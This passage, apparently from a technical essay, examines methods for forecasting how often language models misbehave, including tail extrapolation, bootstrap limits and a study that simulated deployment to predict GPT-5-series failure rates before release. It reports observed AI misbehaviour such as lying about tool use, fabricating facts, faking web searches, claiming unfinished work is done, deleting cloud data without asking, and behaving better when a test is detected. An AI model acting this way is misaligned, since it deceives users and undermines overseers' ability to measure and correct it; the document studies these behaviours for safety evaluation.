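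Statisticians face the same trade-off when they fit a tail to all the values above a chosen threshold. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) discusses it for storm-wave records, where a lower threshold adds bias and a higher one adds random error.

A tail can approach its limiting shape very slowly. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) gives the shape parameter ξ at a given threshold as roughly the derivative of (1−F)/f, where F is the cumulative distribution and f is the density. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that ξ is 0. For normally distributed scores, the approximation gives about −0.13 at the one-in-100 level, −0.08 at one in 1,000 and −0.05 at one in 100,000. The limit is 0, but an evaluation set of 1,000 queries would still be some way from it.

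Schwarzer and Niekum varied the number of points in their test with 5,000 evaluation prompts from WildChat. They measured error in units equal to the rise in score when queries become 2.7 times rarer. On a straight tail, an error of one unit is like misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 2.7.

One of their scores measured how improbable a reply's words were, on average, according to a small language model. The average forecast was 1.1 units too high with ten points and 6.7 units too high with 500. The researchers attribute the increase to curvature. With reply length as the score, the forecast instead went from too high to too low at about 80 points, as their theory predicts for a straight tail. Jones and colleagues' way of fitting the line is enough to cause that change, so some drift in the forecast doesn't prove that the tail is curved.

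A forecast that barely changes doesn't prove that the tail is straight either. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) points out that estimates at different thresholds use overlapping data, so they don't independently confirm one another. It also reports that an automatic rule, which picks the lowest threshold whose confidence interval contains all the estimates from higher thresholds, usually chose very low thresholds. The paper recommends also checking how well the model fits the highest values.

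*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) plots estimates for simulated datasets whose correct threshold is known. Even there, the uncertainty at high thresholds made it hard to see where the estimates became stable, and the chosen threshold could depend on which ones the analyst compared. A tester should therefore decide in advance which numbers of points to try and report all the resulting forecasts.

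### What the bootstrap can miss

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate uncertainty from a single dataset. The tester draws n queries at random from the original n, with replacement, refits the line, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting forecasts estimates how much a forecast would vary between evaluation sets.

This works badly for the highest value in a sample. The chance that a redrawn set includes the riskiest query is

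1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which is about 63% for large n. The redrawn set then has exactly the same maximum as the original, and no redrawn set can have a higher one. A new evaluation set would almost never have the same maximum and could easily have a higher one. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this argument to prove that the ordinary bootstrap fails for a sample maximum, however large the sample.

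The bootstrap can still work for a forecast that uses many of the highest values. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) proves that the bootstrap is valid for extrapolated tail estimates under certain conditions. The number of tail points must grow with the sample while becoming a smaller share of it, and the bias from the tail's shape must be small compared with the random error. In simulations with 200 and 1,000 observations, the paper's bootstrap intervals were more reliable overall than the standard ones.

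They also applied the method to 2,156 Danish fire insurance claims to estimate the chance of a claim above 300 million kroner, which is larger than any in the data. The standard estimates were stable when based on the largest 45 to 105 claims. A line through ten points is much closer to the case of a single maximum, so their proof gives little reason to trust such a line.

Another option is to draw fewer than n queries each time. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) cites conditions under which this gives the right distribution for a maximum in large samples, but Litvinova and Silvapulle report that these methods don't seem to perform well in samples of realistic size. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) describes a third option, simulating new samples from a distribution with the same tail as the data. For the Gumbel-tail method, a tester could simulate scores from the fitted line,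 refit the line to each simulated set and record the spread of the forecasts. Simulated sets, unlike redrawn ones, can contain queries riskier than any in the original. But the simulation assumes that the fitted tail is correct, so it can't detect curvature.

### Splitting by query or by request

Angell and colleagues' forecast for unseen queries shows how much a test depends on how researchers split the data. They divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, so each request had, on average, seven or eight of its 25 rewordings in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. There is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests appeared in both sets.

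The good fit of these forecasts shows that the risks of some rewordings are a good guide to the risks of other rewordings of the same requests. This is useful to a developer who already knows which requests matter, but the good fit is much weaker evidence about requests that nobody has tested.

A harder test would keep all the rewordings of a request in the same set, with about 93 requests in the evaluation set and 216 in the deployment set. Suppose one request has a risk above 50% in every wording and no other request ever does. The tester wants to estimate the chance that 100 deployment queries include at least one with a risk above 50%.

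| Split | Forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of rewordings | about 28% | about 28% |
| By request, risky request in the evaluation set | 66% | 0% |
| By request, risky request in the deployment set | 0% | 37% |

The last row would occur 70% of the time. Real requests differ less than this, so the error would probably be smaller, but a random split of rewordings would hide almost all of it.

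A random split also hides any measurement error that affects both parts equally. If importance sampling misses a type of harmful output, it does so in both the evaluation and deployment sets. The forecast can then match the measured risks even though both are too low.

Jones and colleagues' random splits have a similar limitation. For each substance in their main tests, one model wrote all the queries from a single set of instructions. The results therefore show how well the method forecasts the risk of more queries from the same source about the same substance, but not how well queries about some substances would predict the risk for another.

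Schwarzer and Niekum used their password game to test a harsher split than holding out requests at random. They deliberately drew the evaluation sets only from the mildest of five families of prompts and the deployment sets from the other four. Before any training to improve the forecasts, the mean squared log error was 13.8, compared with 3.1 for random splits. The typical error rose from a factor of about 60 to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 tests. A developer whose queries fall into known groups can test both random splits and splits that hold out whole groups. A much larger error when whole groups are held out would be a reason to collect more groups before adding more queries to the existing ones.

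## Checking forecasts against behaviour after release

The tests so far compare a forecast with results on more queries from the same collection. A stricter test is to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, release it, and measure how often it does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series.

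### How the simulation works

Deployment simulation, as they call the method, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category of misbehavior and grade the replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
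5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Each conversation opening is a query, and the new model responds to it once. Sampling one response per query suits a company with millions of logged conversations, because it can get another query with almost no effort.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. Of the study's 20 categories, 11 covered disallowed content, such as harassment or praise for extremism, and most of the others covered deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

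The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Rates may differ in those conversations. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, although the researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several.

### What the researchers registered, and when

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were real predictions. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers applied the method after the fact.

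They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, which they describe as before the release. But their measurement window opened on March 12, supposedly seven days after release, which implies a release on March 5, the day before they registered. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21.

A more important change came on April 20, after the model's release, when the team made and registered new forecasts using a more realistic version of the simulation. The team still hadn't seen the results. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

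The team compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's rate in each category as the forecast. The other uses scores on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's regular test built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To turn those scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.

After seeing the real rates, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation did better and the p-value for its average advantage.

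| Version of the GPT-5.4 analysis | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered March 6 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered April 20 | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Correcting the one miscopied rate turned its small average advantage into a small disadvantage. The simulation still beat Challenging Prompts after the corrections, but Williams and colleagues say this no longer counts as a confirmed prediction because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

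### Good at large changes, no better overall

Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

A correlation of 0.91 is limited evidence of a good forecast, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. Almost any sensible forecast will therefore correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest is a factor of 21 for the simulation and 5 for the old rates.

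These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level to within 5%. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in that rate, but it also tripled.

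The formal test depends heavily on a few common categories. It scores a forecast q by how improbable q makes the observed count of K failures in N replies:

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

Lower scores are better. Under this rule, an error on a common behavior raises the score far more than a similar error on a rare one. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5 and the one for extremism by a factor of 3.5, but the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the score. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored slightly worse than the old rates.

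The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall when the change was large. Across the three releases, the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the test found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine.

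This is partly because the direction comes from comparing a simulation of the old model with one of the new. If both simulations understate harassment, the direction can still be right.

A developer can't know before release which categories will change a lot, so the figure of 12 out of 13 doesn't give the chance that a particular forecast is right. The same selection affects the comparison with the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but the old rate was bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. The simulation was closer in three of the nine categories that changed less.

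### How much of the error is luck

Both the forecast and the observed rate come from samples, so they would differ somewhat even if the simulation were perfect. If the simulated sample contains k₁ failures and the real one k₂, and the true rates are equal, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two measured rates has a standard error of about

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

The counts are binomial, so this covers both the luck of which conversations the researchers drew and the luck of each run.

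Self-harm failures are rare: the forecast of 5.5 per 100,000 corresponds to about 11 in 200,000 simulated replies, and the observed rate of 3.7 per 100,000 to about 26 in 700,000 real ones. The log of the ratio between the two rates has a standard error of 0.36, so if the true rates were equal, the measured rates would be within a factor of 2 of each other 95% of the time. They differed by a factor of 1.5, which chance can easily explain.

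Fabricated facts are common, with about 250 in the simulation and about 2,260 in the real sample. The standard error of the log ratio of the two rates is 0.07, so chance alone would keep the rates within a factor of 1.14 of each other about 95% of the time. The forecast was off by a factor of 2.5. Related conversations, such as several from one user, would make chance variation somewhat larger than this formula allows, but it would have to be seven times as large on the log scale to explain the gap.

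Luck can't explain calculator hacking either. At the observed rate, 200,000 replies should include about 70 cases, and the simulation produced about three.

When a sample contains no failures, the ratio between two rates is zero or undefined. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N with

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This hardly changes a rate based on hundreds of failures, but it matters for very rare categories. No failures in 200,000 replies becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000, and no failures in 700,000 becomes 0.07. If a behavior never appeared in either sample, the forecast would therefore seem wrong by a factor of 3.5. Readers of a table of such errors should check the counts behind the rarest categories.

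### The simulated environment and the changed conversations

The rest of the error has two possible sources. The simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, and people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings from real GPT-5.4 conversations. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

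forecast / observed = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / observed rate)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the changed conversations, since everything else is the same. The second ratio measures the effect of the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. The two effects can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

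The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this mismatch.

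A change in conversations alters the distribution of queries, while a change in environment alters the per-query risk, p. For common behaviors in this study, random variation was a minor problem. The simulation went wrong mostly because it measured a different p from the one users faced, so a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations also gives each query a second run, which is in principle enough to measure the between-query share for real traffic. Williams and colleagues published only the overall rates, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, gives indirect evidence. OpenAI calculated the range of differences between simulated and real rates to expect by chance, first treating the two samples as unrelated and then accounting for their shared conversations. The second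 calculation should have narrowed the ranges by about 30% if half the variation were between queries, and by about two thirds if 90% were, but they hardly changed.

This suggests that failures in ordinary conversations are more like model A's than model B's. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI gives no figures for the comparison and an unrealistic environment would also make the two runs of a query disagree more often.

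### Tools and signs of a test

A realistic environment is hardest to build when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a language model judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time,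 about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the tasks in every group of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test has a lower p in the test than in use. Conversations taken from real traffic largely avoid this problem.

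The simulated conversations didn't match real ones perfectly. References to being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the lower rate in simulation to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test.

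### Drift within a deployment

Even a perfect simulation would forecast a single rate, but the real rate may change over time. The researchers compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories that varied most.

Users' conversations may not have changed this much. OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in use, and Williams and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these updates from those of changes in the conversations.

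Chance probably contributes as well, because a week's sample is much smaller than a whole deployment's. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. If a behavior had a constant rate of 10 per 100,000, an average week would contain five cases, and three one week and seven the next would be unremarkable. Whole deployments would have about 20 cases each, so chance would make their rates vary less than the weekly rates. The weekly comparison left out GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data.

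If the drift is real, a developer should use the most recent conversations available. For GPT-5.4, the researchers used openings from December 11 to January 31 to forecast rates for March 12 to 26, so even the newest opening was almost six weeks old when the forecast period began. They chose a long period to cover a wider range of conversations and reduce seasonal variation, but now think more recent data might have been better.

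### What the samples are too small to find

The third step of the method, the search for new kinds of misbehavior, can only find behavior that appears in the sample. The researchers assumed that it would find anything that occurred at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The researchers chose this rate as the threshold so that, with up to ten new kinds of misbehavior, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

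The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. If the assumption holds, this is good evidence that none had a rate above 2.9 per 100,000. The evidence for the assumption is limited, as Williams and colleagues say. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehavior in the whole period, and the search would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, but it was also quite common.

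Those 700,000 conversations took place after release. A simulation with 200,000 openings, the number available from GPT-5.2, can give the same assurance only for behaviors above about 10 per 100,000. OpenAI puts the limit for measuring the rate of a known behavior at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

Much rarer failures are unlikely to appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 93% chance of being absent from a sample of 700,000, and a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, it would still happen about 250 times a day.

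Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling applied to queries, and a developer can do it with its own logs because it chooses the sampling probabilities. The sample still can't include conversations that nobody has had yet, such as ones that use a tool the old model lacked.

### Public conversations as a substitute evaluation set

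Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs. To see how much that matters, the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 of the public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models and graders stayed the same, so this directly tests how much a forecast depends on the evaluation set.

The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, whose queries were two or three years old, and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The error was about 40% larger with the older queries, though WildChat's smaller sample probably explains some of the difference. WildChat was much worse at ranking models, correctly predicting which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

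Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report more detailed results for five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of them. The old conversations could still reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the same rate as in real use, although the behavior didn't exist when people wrote those messages.

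Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to agents and tools as in the others. These six include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The WildChat conversations provide few occasions for such failures, since about two thirds have no more than two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting. The average error of 2.44 is therefore a poor guide for anyone testing an agent.

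Outside testers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. Without it, the average WildChat error for deception and similar categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind with several models. The first appeared in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), with a predicted harassment rate of about 47 per 100,000 replies. A revised forecast in April, based on a more realistic simulation, lowered this to 36.5. The observed rate was 63.4, so the more realistic simulation gave a worse forecast for this category.

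OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was 8.6 per 100,000, or 85% lower. Most of this difference must come from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate, because it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way.

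Because of those changes, OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates. It plans to make such checks possible in future. Nobody can tell whether the forecasts are improving until a developer keeps its simulation and graders fixed from forecast to check.

OpenAI checked the GPT-5.6 simulation itself by running GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were within the range expected from chance. For deception and similar categories, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were outside that range. These figures exclude any error caused by changes in users' conversations, so errors in the actual forecasts could be larger.

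The report also lists four categories in which GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate differed significantly from GPT-5.5's, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for the number of categories. With about 20 categories, as in the June study, chance alone could produce about two such results.

One forecast got a rough check. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring showed increases similar in size to those predicted.

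For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives counts as well as rates. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misalignment 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. By the formula for counting noise, the true reduction on tasks like these is probably between 30% and 69%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference in p between the test and real use is harder to rule out. On 9.6% of the simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that the model did better only because it detected the test, but such awareness may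 not always appear in a model's reasoning.
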